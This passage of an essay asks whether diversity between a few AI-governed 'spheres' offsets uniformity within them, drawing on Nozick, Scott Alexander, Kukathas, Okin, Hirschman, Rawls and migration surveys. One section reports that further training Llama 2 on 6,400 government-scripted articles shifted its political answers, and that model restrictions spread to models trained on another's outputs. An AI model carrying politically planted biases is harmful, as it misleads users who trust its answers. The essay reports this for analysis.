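Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 artificial people discussed topics such as whether population decline is good for the young. They repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions, and their views converged. On one topic, two opposed camps had merged almost completely after 200 rounds. But the same small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played every person and the authority, so the agreement may partly reflect that model's tendencies. The simulation shows that the process can happen but gives little evidence of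 how strongly it affects real people.

Evidence from actual users is mixed. In a large collection of conversations with ChatGPT's underlying models, the range of concepts in people's messages dropped after the release of some new versions and stayed lower. In other cases it rose over time, perhaps because people had found more uses for the models. The data are observational, and a new version may simply have attracted different users or tasks.

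### Models that anyone can retrain

So far, "Chinese model" has meant a model from a Chinese company. That label is less informative for open-weight models, because anyone can train them further. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, a model from the American company Meta, and trained it further on just 6,400 news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. The retrained model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to that government than the original's almost 80% of the time. If the training had had no effect, the figure would have been 50%. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered "yes", while the retrained one answered that it is not, using the term "people's democracy".

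Values can also spread with a model unintentionally. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which the political restrictions of DeepSeek's R1 model persisted in several languages and passed to other models trained on its answers. A developer in Brazil who builds a tutoring app on a Chinese model could therefore find that the tutor avoids the subject of Chinese dissidents. Whether this happens depends on where the restriction is. A filter on the company's servers does not affect a downloaded copy of the model, but a restriction in the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, does. Liu and colleagues could not tell from their tests which kind they were seeing.

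A ruler who wanted a uniform sphere would therefore have to control both what domestic companies build and which models people run. The second is much harder when a capable model fits on a private computer.

### Uniform inside and different outside?

Today's models are not very uniform within each bloc, and models from rival blocs don't always differ much. Gemini and Grok were at opposite ends of the American range. China has far more central control, and 611 generative AI services had completed its compulsory registration by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Yet even on the subjects the government guards most closely, Chinese models' refusal rates ranged from 10% to 60% in Pan and Xu's tests. Outside those subjects, a Chinese model's answers can be about as close to an American model's as to another Chinese model's.

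The present similarity between the blocs' AI systems could change quickly. The companies now compete for many of the same customers and train their models on much of the same text, but the ruler of a sphere might want an AI that enforces a founding constitution. If 6,400 articles can noticeably shift a model's politics, the similarity will last only until someone powerful objects to it.

The differences that do exist also add little to the world's stock of ideas. Abbey, Bazaar and Commune each offered a way of life that people elsewhere could admire or copy. The clearest difference between American and Chinese models is that the Chinese ones withhold help and information about China. This counts as diversity between blocs on any statistical measure, but people elsewhere can't learn much from a refusal, and it leaves people in China with fewer ways to find out how others live.

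## What do meta-utopia and archipelago designs require?

Philosophers and bloggers have designed worlds in which every community may be as uniform as it likes, because anyone who dislikes one can join another. These designs are the best case that differences between societies can make up for sameness within them, but they depend on conditions that a world of two or three AI spheres would mostly not meet.

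The best-known design comes from Robert Nozick's book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick argued that the only legitimate state is a "minimal" one, which protects only people's lives, liberty, property and contracts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*. For most of the book he defends this state by appealing to individual rights. In Part III he tries to reach the same conclusion without them, by asking what a utopia would be.

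### Worlds made by imagining them

Nozick begins from the fact that people differ in which world they would most like to live in (summarised in the Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia*, 2023). This means no single world can be best for everybody, so he looks for a test that many different worlds could pass.

In *The framework for utopia*, the philosopher Ralf Bader reconstructs the test as a thought experiment. You can create any world and its inhabitants by imagining them. Everyone in your world has the same power, so each person can stay or imagine another world and live there instead. If you imagine a world in which everybody serves you, they will soon leave for worlds they prefer. A world is stable when nobody in it can imagine another that they would rather live in and that they believe would itself be stable. A stable world is the best available by its inhabitants' own standards,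 and Nozick counts it as a utopia.

Nozick also forbids you to choose what your world's inhabitants want. Otherwise you could fill it with people who love waiting on you, and any world would pass the test.

The definition is circular, since whether a world is stable depends on whether the worlds its people would prefer are stable. This can lead to a contradiction, although Bader thinks the circle is harmless, while granting that the full conditions may go on for ever. Suppose only three worlds are possible, and somebody in A prefers B, somebody in B prefers C, and somebody in C prefers A. If A is stable, B must be unstable, or somebody in A would leave for it. But B is unstable only if C is stable, and C is stable only if A is unstable, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that A is unstable leads to a contradiction too. Nozick could avoid this by requiring that nobody can imagine any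 world they would prefer, stable or not, but then a good society would fail the test if one resident could imagine a world where devoted servants looked after them.

As Bader points out, people in a utopia on Nozick's model have to agree only on which institutions are best, so they can differ about nearly everything else. An AI sphere that teaches every child one faith is far more uniform than Nozick's communities need to be. Variety also has no value of its own in the model. If everyone wanted the same institutions, a single community would be the right outcome. The differences between Abbey, Bazaar and Commune therefore have value only if they let people live where they want to.

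### When founding and leaving cost something

In the real world, people start and join communities instead of imagining worlds. Bader calls a framework a meta-utopia if every community in it is a utopia for its own members. But moving between communities is expensive, and communities, unlike imagined worlds, can interfere with one another.

Suppose a woman rates life in her town at 5 out of 10 and life in another town at 8, but the burden of moving would equal a loss of 4 points. She stays, and to an outsider her town looks as stable as one that everybody loves. Bader concludes that stability proves a utopia only where nobody forces people to stay and moving is no burden. Since moving is always some burden, a stable population is weak evidence that people live where they want to.

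A community can fail to form even when enough people want it. For example, 500 people might all be happier in a new town that needs 300 residents to support a school and a clinic, but if nobody will go first, all 500 stay where they are. Bader also mentions people who avoid a better community because they wrongly expect it to collapse, and people who know they should leave but keep putting it off.

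### Does the framework have to be a minimal state?

Nozick identifies the framework with the minimal state. Bader finds three arguments for this and thinks none of them establishes the conclusion Nozick wanted.

One argument for the minimal state is that it is inspiring because people could pursue their dreams inside it, even if a state that only keeps the peace seems dull. Bader replies that this will inspire people who value free choice or variety, but not those who think everybody should live by one creed. Many larger states also leave room for experiments, so the argument doesn't favour the minimal one.

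Bader is more sympathetic to the argument that the minimal state is common ground. The minimal state rules out nobody's utopia, whereas a state that does more, for instance by banning communal property, rules out somebody's. Even people whom Nozick calls imperialists, who would force their ideal on others, can live by it among themselves. No framework could satisfy their wish to rule everyone else and also give everyone else the community they want. Bader therefore agrees that the minimal state is the most extensive one compatible with every ideal, as long as we count only people's wishes about their own community.

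That still proves less than Nozick needed. It sets an upper limit on the state but no lower one, so a weaker state, or none, might do as well. It also leaves open who owns what, which a state must settle before it can protect property. Nozick's theory of utopia also conflicts with his theory of rights. If someone signs up to a community for ten years and changes her mind after two, his theory of rights allows the community to hold her to the contract, while his theory of utopia requires that she be free to leave.

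Worse, stability depends only on the people who are present and what they want now. Bader observes that a community could become stable by killing or brainwashing its malcontents. Nozick's theory of rights forbids the killing, but Part III was supposed to work without that theory.

The brainwashing problem is the most important one for AI spheres. Nozick's restriction stops you from imagining inhabitants who already love your world, but Part III has no matching rule against raising people to love it. After two generations of AI schooling, nobody in Bazaar wants to live anywhere else, so Bazaar has become a utopia by the test of stability. I doubt many of Nozick's admirers would accept that verdict, and to reject it they need to explain which wishes count.

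The remaining argument treats the framework as the best means of finding a good society. Nobody knows enough to design one from scratch, so it is wiser to let many communities try and let people leave the ones that fail. Nozick calls this a filter device, as opposed to a design device. Bader accepts that filtering has advantages but thinks the best kind of state for it will depend on circumstances. A larger state might pay people's moving costs, or subsidise experiments if too few people were trying them. The argument could even justify coercion. If a village would collapse without its only doctor, forcing the doctor to stay might let everyone else keep the life they want. So the argument can't support the absolute rights that Nozick defends in the rest of the book.

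The political theorist Chandran Kukathas (2011), in *E pluribus plurum, or, how to fail to back into a state*, also rejects Nozick's equation of the framework with the minimal state. He thinks Nozick's utopia can be achieved only outside the state. Mark Friedman sets out Kukathas's reasons in *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, a post on the blog Natural Rights Libertarian. Even a minimal state must collect taxes, which could destroy communities that produce little surplus. A state that guarantees exit must also decide how easy to make it, and each answer favours some communities over others. The state eventually becomes a way of life itself, with the power to reshape society in its own interests.

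Friedman replies that Nozick was describing an ideal. If decent people in a stateless world would arrive at a minimal state through a series of fair bargains, the bad behaviour of actual states doesn't discredit that ideal. Friedman adds that he knows of no territory where orderly anarchy protects people's rights. This is a fair defence of Nozick as a theorist, but it is less useful to anyone who wants to build the framework, because they would have to start from the actual states that Kukathas criticises.

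### Alexander's Archipelago

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, proposes a similar design in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), published on his blog Slate Star Codex. He recalls trying to diet while colleagues kept leaving open boxes of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge. Nobody forced him to eat one, but he always did. Liberals usually want the government to prevent harm, and Alexander distinguishes a strict version of that principle, which covers only violence and theft, from a loose one, which also covers indirect harms such as tobacco advertising. The strict version doesn't account for how surroundings affect people. The loose version lets every faction claim that its opponents are damaging society, which restarts the fights that liberalism was meant to end.

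His solution is to separate the factions. A wizard reveals an uninhabited archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a self-sustaining colony. Religious conservatives, social justice activists, free marketeers and dieters each settle an island with its own charter. An island may be a democracy or an absolute monarchy.

Above the islands is a central government, UniGov, which has more to do than Nozick's minimal state:

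- It commands a joint army, whose job is to stop any island from invading another.
- It deals with harms that cross the water. If one island's carbon emissions threaten to flood another, UniGov makes it stop, by force if necessary.
- It prevents what Alexander calls "memetic contamination". Each island decides how much contact it wants with outside ideas, and nobody may broadcast to it against its will.
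- It guarantees exit. Anyone can walk into a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket out, and in Alexander's half-joking version UniGov burns down the city of anybody who tries to stop them.
- It runs a capital that admits everyone, since other islands may turn newcomers away.
- It taxes people who exploit the system, for example by raising their children on an island with high taxes and good schools and then leaving.

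Children get special treatment because they never chose their island. Alexander's example is a lesbian atheist born to conservative Christians. A free ticket helps her only if she knows it exists and doesn't think using it is wicked. UniGov therefore enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends a teacher to every community. Each child learns about the other islands and where to find the nearest UniGov representative, and gets a basic picture of the world free of indoctrination.

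This is in tension with the rule on outside ideas. An island can shut out foreign books and broadcasts, so the class may be the only time its residents hear about other ways to live. A man who starts to doubt his community at forty would have to rely on what he remembers from school.

Alexander admits that we have no empty archipelago, and he doubts that exit rights work well in practice. Americans can move to Canada or another state, yet few do so for political reasons, because they have homes, jobs and families. He treats Archipelago as a pure case for comparison. For the real world he suggests subcultures and online communities, which let people choose much of their social life without leaving their country.

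Critics object that a society founded by a wizard can teach us nothing about our own. Defenders answer that no model fits reality completely, and that this one helps people judge whether a change, such as a state's secession, would bring the world closer to free association. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the complaint that Alexander never explains who staffs UniGov, who controls its army or who writes the lesson that every child must hear. Islanders pay taxes to UniGov, but he doesn't say they have a vote in it. Critics also expect the islands to be unstable. If anyone facing punishment can leave and start afresh, strict communities may break up into tiny ones. People may also stay on an island whose rules they dislike because it is big enough to make the modern goods they need.

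Archipelago began as an online role-playing game with about two dozen players, according to another version of *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Alexander, 2014). Their societies included liberal democracies, monastic orders and tribes of cannibals. The game faded after about a year. Several important players had left at once, and Alexander, who had given himself absolute power, had tried to shape the story more than some of the others liked. A game proves little about governments, but this one illustrates the worry about UniGov.

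In the same version of the post, Alexander credits the blogger Curtis Yarvin, writing as Mencius Moldbug, with inventing the same utopia from conservative principles. In Moldbug's Patchwork, thousands of small sovereign territories each belong to a company, whose shareholders choose the management. Residents have no vote, but they can move. The owners are supposed to govern well because good government attracts residents and raises property values. Patchwork has no UniGov to teach the children or guarantee that residents can leave, so residents must rely on the owners wanting to keep them as customers. The anthology *Patchwork, A Reader*, from Cave Complex, reprints Moldbug's essay beside Alexander's.

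### Two or three spheres are too few

These designs differ in their politics but rely on much the same conditions: there are many communities, new ones are easy to found, members are free to leave, another community will admit them, they have information about the alternatives, and an enforcer favours no community. Patchwork leaves out the enforcer, and Nozick says little about who must admit whom. Both omissions weaken the designs.

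How well such a design suits people depends heavily on how many communities it offers. Suppose ten yes-or-no questions settle how a community lives, and people's answers are evenly split and unrelated to one another. In a single worldwide community, the average person objects to five of the ten rules. If a second community has the opposite rules and everyone can move for free, the average falls only to about 3.8. Suiting everybody exactly would take 1,024 communities. Real opinions come in clusters, so fewer would do, but two or three would still leave most people living under many rules they reject.

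Founding a new sphere would be close to impossible. A new community needs land, chips and some way to stop a great power from absorbing it, and every habitable territory already has an owner. Software may not be the main obstacle, because open-weight models have made capable AI easy to copy. Founding a small community inside a sphere would be much easier, but a uniform sphere by definition doesn't allow it. This also rules out Alexander's practical suggestion of subcultures, which are a form of diversity within a sphere. He turned to them because he didn't think large numbers of people would move between countries.

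The threat of people leaving improves a government only if its ruler needs them. Alexander and Moldbug both expect this threat to work, and Alexander gives the example of a factory owner who has to treat workers better once they can leave for the factory down the road. That owner needs workers, but a ruler whose AI systems run the factories and staff the army loses little when a million people leave. Such a ruler might be more willing than past dictators were to open the border, but would have less reason to change anything to keep people.

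A person who leaves one sphere needs another to admit them. If every foreign sphere turned away half of all applicants at random, a person with one foreign sphere to try would have a 50% chance of finding no home, compared with 25% for two spheres and about one in a thousand for ten. In practice refusals wouldn't be random, because every sphere would have an incentive to reject the same people, the old and the sick. Alexander's open capital solves this problem for everyone, but a world split between two or three powers has no obvious equivalent.

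It is at least possible to inform people about how others live, through radio, smuggled books and foreign AI models. But in a full AI sphere the ruler would control both the schools and the news. UniGov's visiting teacher is meant to get around this control, so the ruler would have a strong reason to keep the teacher out.

### An enforcer above the spheres

UniGov protects communities from one another and individuals from their own community. Two or three spheres could keep communities safe from one another without an enforcer if defence dominance made conquest too difficult. But the same defences would keep out anyone who came to help a resident leave. Defence dominance can therefore preserve diversity between spheres while making the people inside them harder to protect.

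*A nightwatchman on every probe* (Forethought, August 2026) proposes putting an enforcer inside each territory instead. The paper, from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, is about settling space. It warns of "galactic anarchy", in which each star system governs itself and none can punish another. If an aggressor seized a galaxy, the neighbours might not hear of it for millions of years.

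Some harms would be too large to leave unpoliced even if every system could defend itself. Settlers might waste enormous resources racing to claim territory. A reckless civilisation might, if physics allows it, trigger vacuum decay, which would destroy everything in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. A cruel one might create suffering on a scale far beyond anything on Earth. Forethought considers it statistically certain that some civilisations will go wrong as cultures diverge across billions of galaxies.

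The proposed remedy is to require every probe leaving the solar system to carry a superintelligent AI called the nightwatchman. It would monitor the colony's industry and computing to ensure that it stayed more powerful than anyone there. It would enforce a short universal code that requires respect for property rights and forbids destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering. Any probe leaving the colony would also have to carry a copy of the nightwatchman. Colonists could ask it to enforce contracts with distant partners, and it might collect taxes for projects that benefit everyone. A legitimate authority, such as a vote of all the colonies, could update the code. The colonists would govern themselves in everything else.

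The idea comes from a supplement to AI 2040, a set of scenarios and plans. Even a short code is hard to write. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* notes that, according to the supplement, a superintelligence might have to reflect seriously to define torture and slavery, partly because it is unclear which experiences are bad.

Forethought acknowledges several drawbacks. Installing the nightwatchmen would be a lock-in event, and a bad code could block moral progress everywhere. The surveillance would have to be extensive, perhaps covering every large industrial site. Identical nightwatchmen might also share a bug. Using several designs guards against that, but makes it more likely that at least one is faulty. If each design independently had a 1% chance of a serious flaw, using one design would mean a 1% chance that every nightwatchman is flawed. With ten designs, it would be extremely unlikely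 that all were flawed, but the chance that at least one was would be nearly 10%, and one rogue system may be enough to start vacuum decay.

The paper suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect each other, though nothing would then prevent suffering. Its authors would probably oppose the whole scheme without strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. They don't think any present government should have this kind of power.

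The nightwatchman's code doesn't include a right to leave, which is a large gap if it is to enforce a meta-utopia. A colony could raise every child in one creed and refuse all requests to emigrate, and the nightwatchman would have no reason to step in unless the suffering became astronomical. This is hardly an oversight, since Forethought designed it to prevent catastrophes. Adding free exit and a UniGov-style lesson for children would close the gap, but the nightwatchman would then have to watch families and schools as well as factories. It would also have to settle Kukathas's question of how easy leaving should be, with far more power than any state he had in mind.

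Timing is also a problem on Earth. Forethought would install the nightwatchman before a colony exists, when nobody is there to refuse it. AI spheres would already have rulers, and each ruler would have to accept a machine stronger than their own army, running a code that rivals had helped to write. If rulers trusted one another that much, they could agree to open their borders without a nightwatchman.

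## What is owed to people who cannot leave?

Nozick's and Alexander's designs depend on people being able to move, and in a world of two or three AI spheres many people could not. The freedom of believers in Abbey is a poor answer to the devout woman whom guards stop at Bazaar's border. The objection can be put as a short argument:

1. Something compensates a person for a loss only if that person receives it.
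2. A believer confined to Bazaar receives nothing from the freedom of believers in Abbey.
3. The difference between Abbey and Bazaar therefore doesn't compensate her for the uniformity of Bazaar.

The first premise follows from what compensation means. An insurer that owes a family for a burned house can't settle the debt by paying a stranger. The second premise is factual, and it would be false if the woman could move or if Abbey's example led Bazaar's ruler to relent. Most of the philosophical debate is about moving.

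### Separate persons

The argument draws on an objection to utilitarianism that John Rawls made in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and Nozick made three years later. Utilitarianism is the view that we should produce the greatest total well-being. It makes sense for you to put up with a painful operation now to gain ten healthy years, because you are the one who gets those years. A utilitarian applies the same reasoning to society, so one person may be harmed if that spares other people a greater harm. Rawls objected that society contains many distinct people, each with their own aims. Nozick wrote that there are "only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives".

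The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Nozick points out that both men dismissed utilitarianism too easily. A utilitarian doesn't have to imagine society as one person. They can hold that reducing total losses is rational whoever bears them, and that prudence is the special case in which only one person is affected. The article also separates two claims that Nozick treated as one: that gains and losses can't be added together across different lives, and that imposing losses on people for the benefit of others wrongs them.

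The argument about the woman in Bazaar depends on neither claim. A utilitarian can accept that nobody has compensated her and still think that the gains to other people outweigh her loss. The argument only rules out treating her loss as though it had been compensated. A critic needs Nozick's stronger claim, or something like it, to show that her ruler wrongs her.

With closed borders, though, the gains to other people may be very small. In a single worldwide Bazaar, the 100 million people who want to live by trade would be able to. In the three-sphere world, each territory began with the same mix of people, so each ideal suits a third of those who live under it. That is about 33 million people in each sphere, or 100 million in total, the same number as in the single Bazaar.

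Spheres do better if like-minded people already live near one another. With the two blocs whose average answers are 4 and 6, one ruler who imposed a 5 on everybody would produce a misfit of 5, while two rulers who each imposed their own bloc's average would produce a misfit of 4. Misfit falls by one fifth, which is the share of the variance that lies between the blocs. Desmet and colleagues put that share at about 7% for countries, so even 76 closed spheres, each set at its own country's average, would suit their residents only slightly better than one world average would. If people cannot move, then, diversity between spheres does little for them, even by a utilitarian's measure.

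### Options have to be open to someone

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave another reason to look at each person's situation. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he argued that people are autonomous, or part-authors of their own lives, only if they have the necessary mental abilities, are free from coercion and manipulation, and have an adequate range of options. He imagined a man who has fallen into a pit and will never get out. The man has enough food and can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his left ear. He makes choices all day, but none of them matters much. People outside the pit can choose careers and spouses, but that doesn't give him an adequate range of options.

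Raz's test requires a good range of worthwhile options, but no particular option has to be among them. If Bazaar lets the devout woman choose among a thousand occupations, marry whom she likes and pray at home, she may have an adequate range even though the life she most wants is missing. Commune does worse on this test because AI systems there allocate all work. By Raz's standard, some uniform spheres are therefore worse than others, and a ruler could meet much of that standard by allowing variety in everything except the official ideal.

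### Kukathas's archipelago

Chandran Kukathas, who criticised Nozick's minimal state, is also the best-known defender of leaving illiberal communities alone. In *The liberal archipelago*, Kukathas (2003) bases a free society on freedom of association. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021) describes his associations as islands and the liberal society as the sea around them. An island can have illiberal rules and enforce them on its members. The society is liberal because people may form islands and move between them. Norton adds that most liberals think these freedoms are necessary, but Kukathas is unusual in thinking they are sufficient.

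In this scheme, the individual has one fundamental right, the right to leave. Kukathas, as quoted in *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* (Fagan, 2006), calls it inalienable and says it holds whether or not the community recognises it. A community must not stop people from leaving, but it doesn't have to value freedom or prepare anyone to leave.

Kukathas (2001), in *Is feminism bad for multiculturalism?*, rejects cultural rights altogether. He would give a group no subsidy for its language and no exemption from the ordinary law, and he would let it die out if its members drift away. In his view, groups matter only because they matter to individuals. When immigrant parents force a daughter to marry, he thinks a court is right to annul the marriage, since the parents can't expect the wider society to enforce their customs.

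He opposes further intervention mainly because he distrusts whoever would intervene. If powerful men dominate a small community, powerful people with their own interests will probably also run any state strong enough to overrule them. His example is Australia, where governments took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families and placed them in white foster homes. Many of the officials meant well and thought they were giving the children a better education, but the removals caused terrible suffering to the children and their parents. The practice began to end only in the 1970s.

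### Who can use a right to leave?

In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), the feminist political philosopher Susan Moller Okin replied to theories of this kind. *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* (Ben-Porath, 2010) quotes her as saying that any liberal defence of group rights must let the individual's right to leave override them. But she argued that girls and women often have the most reason to leave and the least ability to do so. In many traditional communities, girls get less schooling than their brothers, marry early or with little say, and learn from childhood that a good woman serves her family. At twenty-five a woman may have three children, no qualifications and no idea who she would be anywhere else.

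Okin also asked why leaving should be the remedy. A Catholic woman who loves her church and wants women to have a say in running it doesn't want to become a Protestant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association*, Okin thought that reformers could concentrate on giving women a significant voice inside their families and cultures. But the entry adds that strengthening members' rights to stay and be heard invites the state to dictate how associations run themselves.

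The same entry lists four conditions that the political theorist William Galston set for a meaningful right to leave. People must know that alternatives exist, be able to assess them, be free of brainwashing, and be fit to take part in another way of life. Galston was thinking of groups inside a liberal state. Anyone leaving a country also needs money and another state that will admit them.

In *Culture and Equality* (2001), the British political philosopher Brian Barry distinguished between the losses people suffer when they leave a group. Some are inherent in leaving. A Catholic who leaves the Church loses its sacraments, and no government could prevent that. Others come from people exercising their own freedom, as when someone's friends stop inviting them to dinner after they leave. Barry thought the state should step in only against losses that a group has no right to impose, for example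 when an employer sacks somebody for leaving the employer's church.

Property is a harder case. Hutterites, a Christian sect, own everything in common. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against two men who had sued for a share of their colony's assets after it expelled them, so they left with nothing after years of work there. An AI sphere could put all its residents in that position without passing any harsh law. If the ruler's machines produce nearly all the wealth and residents live on a monthly allowance, anyone who leaves loses their whole income.

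Fagan adds that for some people leaving their culture would mean becoming somebody else, so an equal legal right to leave gives them a very unequal opportunity. He cites research by Sawitri Saharso on abused Hindu wives in the Netherlands. Dutch law let them divorce like anybody else, but their religion forbade it, their parents' families would be disgraced if they came home, and their standing as grown women depended on marriage. One woman described her culture as "like blood coursing through every vein in my body". Fagan doesn't claim that culture determines everyone's identity, and he accepts that many people leave and thrive.

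Weinstock (2005), in *Beyond exit rights*, questions what defenders of exit rights often infer when someone stays in a group. They reason that if nothing objectively stops a woman from leaving and she remains despite harsh treatment, the state should conclude that she values membership more than an end to the harshness.

Even if the conclusion is true, it settles very little. Suppose a woman would rate life in her community at 9 without the abuse, the abuse lowers that rating by 3 points, and she would rate life outside at 5. She stays, because 6 is better than 5. Her decision shows that she values the community a great deal, but not that the abuse is acceptable or that she accepts it. The community's leaders could make her life almost a point worse before she would leave. The more people love their home and the worse their alternatives are, the worse their leaders can treat them without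 driving them out.

### Kukathas's replies

Kukathas concedes much of this in a 2001 article answering earlier essays by Okin, which made several of the same points. Asked whether his theory tolerates the differences in power that Okin describes, he answers "inescapably yes". He grants that elites usually dominate, that families bully daughters into bad marriages, and that people go along with customs because they have been raised to. He disagrees with her about what to do.

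Some people seem to accept a custom only because of their upbringing. One reply is that if officials dismiss a woman's stated wishes as the product of conditioning, they take away what little say she had. Kukathas thinks her acquiescence gives the custom a minimal legitimacy, enough to make outsiders cautious about using force, though he doesn't treat it as full consent. People may still criticise the custom and try to change it.

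Another reply concerns what freedom is. As Fagan quotes him, Kukathas thinks people's freedom depends on "whether they may act in accordance with" their preferences, not on where those preferences came from. On his view, people can also be free to leave even if leaving would be very hard or mean losing a great deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this makes a wife who is poor, psychologically tormented and terrified of the outside world free to leave her husband. Many readers will take that as a refutation. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, share Kukathas's wish to protect conscience but argue that his version of exit fails to do so, because people need to be actually able to leave as well as free from coercion.

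His argument from distrust is much stronger, but it doesn't help defend AI spheres. Kukathas wants to keep power from concentrating, and an AI sphere would concentrate it about as much as possible. The communities he has in mind are weak, because they have no army and wither if they lose their members' loyalty. Bazaar's courts, police and schools will keep working whatever its residents think. If a well-meaning Australian government was too dangerous to trust with reforming families, a ruler with AGI is far more dangerous. At most, his argument supports caution about building an even greater power above the spheres.

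Unlike the spheres, the communities in the archipelago also exist within a wider society. Someone who leaves a strict sect in Melbourne is still an Australian, with a right to live in the city, look for a job and send their children to school, and doesn't need a second sect to accept them. When spheres cover all the habitable land, someone who leaves one can only go to another, and its ruler can refuse them.

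### Does leaving help the people left behind?

People who leave affect those who can't. The economist Albert Hirschman studied this in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He called leaving a firm, party or country that is getting worse "exit", and staying to protest "voice". Heins (2020) links Hirschman's interest in the subject to the first half of his life, when he fought in the Spanish Civil War and then in the French army against Germany, and repeatedly had to decide whether to stay or go.

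Exit can strengthen protest, because a ruler has reason to listen to people who might otherwise leave. It can also weaken protest, since the people who care most and have the best prospects elsewhere tend to go first. Hirschman began by asking why Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. He concluded that the lorries were part of the problem, because they took away the customers who would have complained the loudest, and the state-owned railway could survive the loss of revenue. He also observed that rulers in Latin America had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile.

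Suppose a million people in Bazaar would join a protest, and it takes half a million to win a concession. If the border opens and 600,000 of them leave, the remaining 400,000 will fail. The emigrants are better off, but people who cannot leave, such as a child or a man caring for his elderly mother, have lost their best chance of change at home. The emigrants' exit does not compensate them for their confinement, just as Abbey's freedom did not.

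Emigration can also strengthen protest. East Germany lost roughly three million people before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and for decades emigration and expulsion deprived it of an effective opposition. But in 1989, when thousands escaped through Hungary, the exodus showed how weak the government was and led people who meant to stay in the country to protest in the streets. Hirschman wrote in 1993 that exit and voice had worked together there.

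An AI sphere would probably be more like the railway than like East Germany. East Germany needed its doctors and engineers, so it suffered when they left, but a ruler whose machines do the work loses little when people leave. Such a ruler would also have less to fear from a strike, so protest might achieve little even if everyone stayed.

### Should free societies tolerate decent illiberal ones?

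Rawls helped make the separateness of persons famous, but he gave whole peoples a large role in his theory of international relations. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argued that liberal societies should tolerate nonliberal societies he called "decent", which means accepting them as equal members in good standing, not merely refraining from invading them.

A decent people doesn't threaten its neighbours. It secures basic human rights, including subsistence, personal property, freedom from slavery and forced occupation, and some liberty of conscience. Its judges sincerely believe that the law serves everyone's good. It need not be a democracy, but it must consult its members through the groups they belong to, and officials must listen to dissent and answer it seriously. In Rawls's invented example, Kazanistan, only Muslims can hold high office, but people of other faiths may practise without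 fear.

His reasons were partly about respect. Liberals accept that reasonable people within a society will disagree about religion and the good life, and he thought something similar applies among peoples. A decent society can reform itself in its own way and is more likely to do so if outsiders don't humiliate it, whereas liberal pressure could produce little but bitterness.

Kok-Chor Tan, in *Toleration, Diversity, and Global Justice* (2000), replied that the analogy fails. A liberal state tolerates an illiberal church, but it doesn't let the church run the government and deny office to unbelievers. Rawls permits abroad what he would forbid at home, and this harms dissenters inside decent societies. Tan thinks governments can criticise such a regime without invading it. Charles Beitz, another cosmopolitan, holds that a people's interests matter only because of the individuals who belong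 to it. On that view, respect for Kazanistan matters to a Christian there only if it makes that person's life better.

The disagreement matters less for AI spheres than it first appears, because a completely uniform sphere would fail Rawls's own test. Commune assigns everyone's work, which looks like forced occupation. To pass, Abbey would have to let other faiths practise and answer people who objected to the religious law, which would end its uniformity. The hierarchical societies Rawls tolerates still contain people who disagree.

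He also required decent societies to allow and assist emigration, because their members don't have equal religious liberty. In a footnote, he considered the objection that a right to emigrate is pointless without a right to be admitted somewhere. He answered that many rights are like that, such as the right to marry, which doesn't guarantee anyone a spouse. But a dissident whom no country will admit has to stay under the government they wanted to escape, while a person whom nobody will marry can still live alone.

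### How many people move?

Few people live outside the country where they were born. IOM's *World Migration Report 2026* (2026) reports the latest UN estimate of 304 million international migrants in mid-2024, or 3.7% of the world's population. The estimate counts people by country of birth where that is known and by citizenship otherwise, according to Destatis' *304 million migrants worldwide* (2025). The share was 2.9% in 1990, so it rose by less than one percentage point in more than three decades, even as travel and communication became cheaper.

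Many more people would like to move. *Desire to Move Permanently to U.S. at New Low*, by Ray and Pugliese, reports that the polling company Gallup asked over 144,000 adults in 140 countries whether they would ideally like to settle permanently in another country. In 2025, 15% said yes, which Gallup estimates represents about 900 million people. The share was 33% in sub-Saharan Africa, 25% in Latin America and the Caribbean, 21% in the European Union and 20% in the United States and Canada.

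These figures don't show that two thirds of would-be migrants are trapped. Ray and Pugliese stress that wishing to move isn't the same as planning to, and some of the 900 million have already migrated once. Gallup's question also doesn't cover people's reasons, and many want higher wages or safer streets but would be happy to keep their own country's values. Still, wealth affects who can leave. The IOM reports that legal routes have been opening up mainly for people from richer countries, while routes for people from poorer ones remain restricted.

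In the three-sphere world, two thirds of people would need to move to live in the sphere they want, eighteen times the share of people who are migrants today. Even the moves people want to make today would strain the most popular destinations. About 134 million adults would choose the United States, which has roughly 340 million residents.

Surveys of this kind would also become less informative as spheres hardened, because Gallup can count only people who can imagine living elsewhere and are willing to tell an interviewer so.

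### Children, refused dissidents and contented minds

Children can't choose to leave and had no say in where they were born. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that they have a right to an "open future", an upbringing that lets them choose among different kinds of life as adults. The best-known test is *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Critics say the ruling closed off most other careers before the children were old enough to have an opinion.

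Rulers can abuse the same principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how China has barred Uyghurs under 18 from mosques and kept their language out of classrooms, partly on the ground that this gives them a more open future. Ben-Porath distrusts intervention in childhood because it can destroy the culture it touches. She discusses a raid in Texas in which officials removed 439 children and young women from the ranch of a polygamous Mormon sect after allegations of rape and forced marriage of minors. Some of the women said they didn't want to go. Her proposal is for adults, so it does little for a child in a sphere where every adult has had the same schooling.

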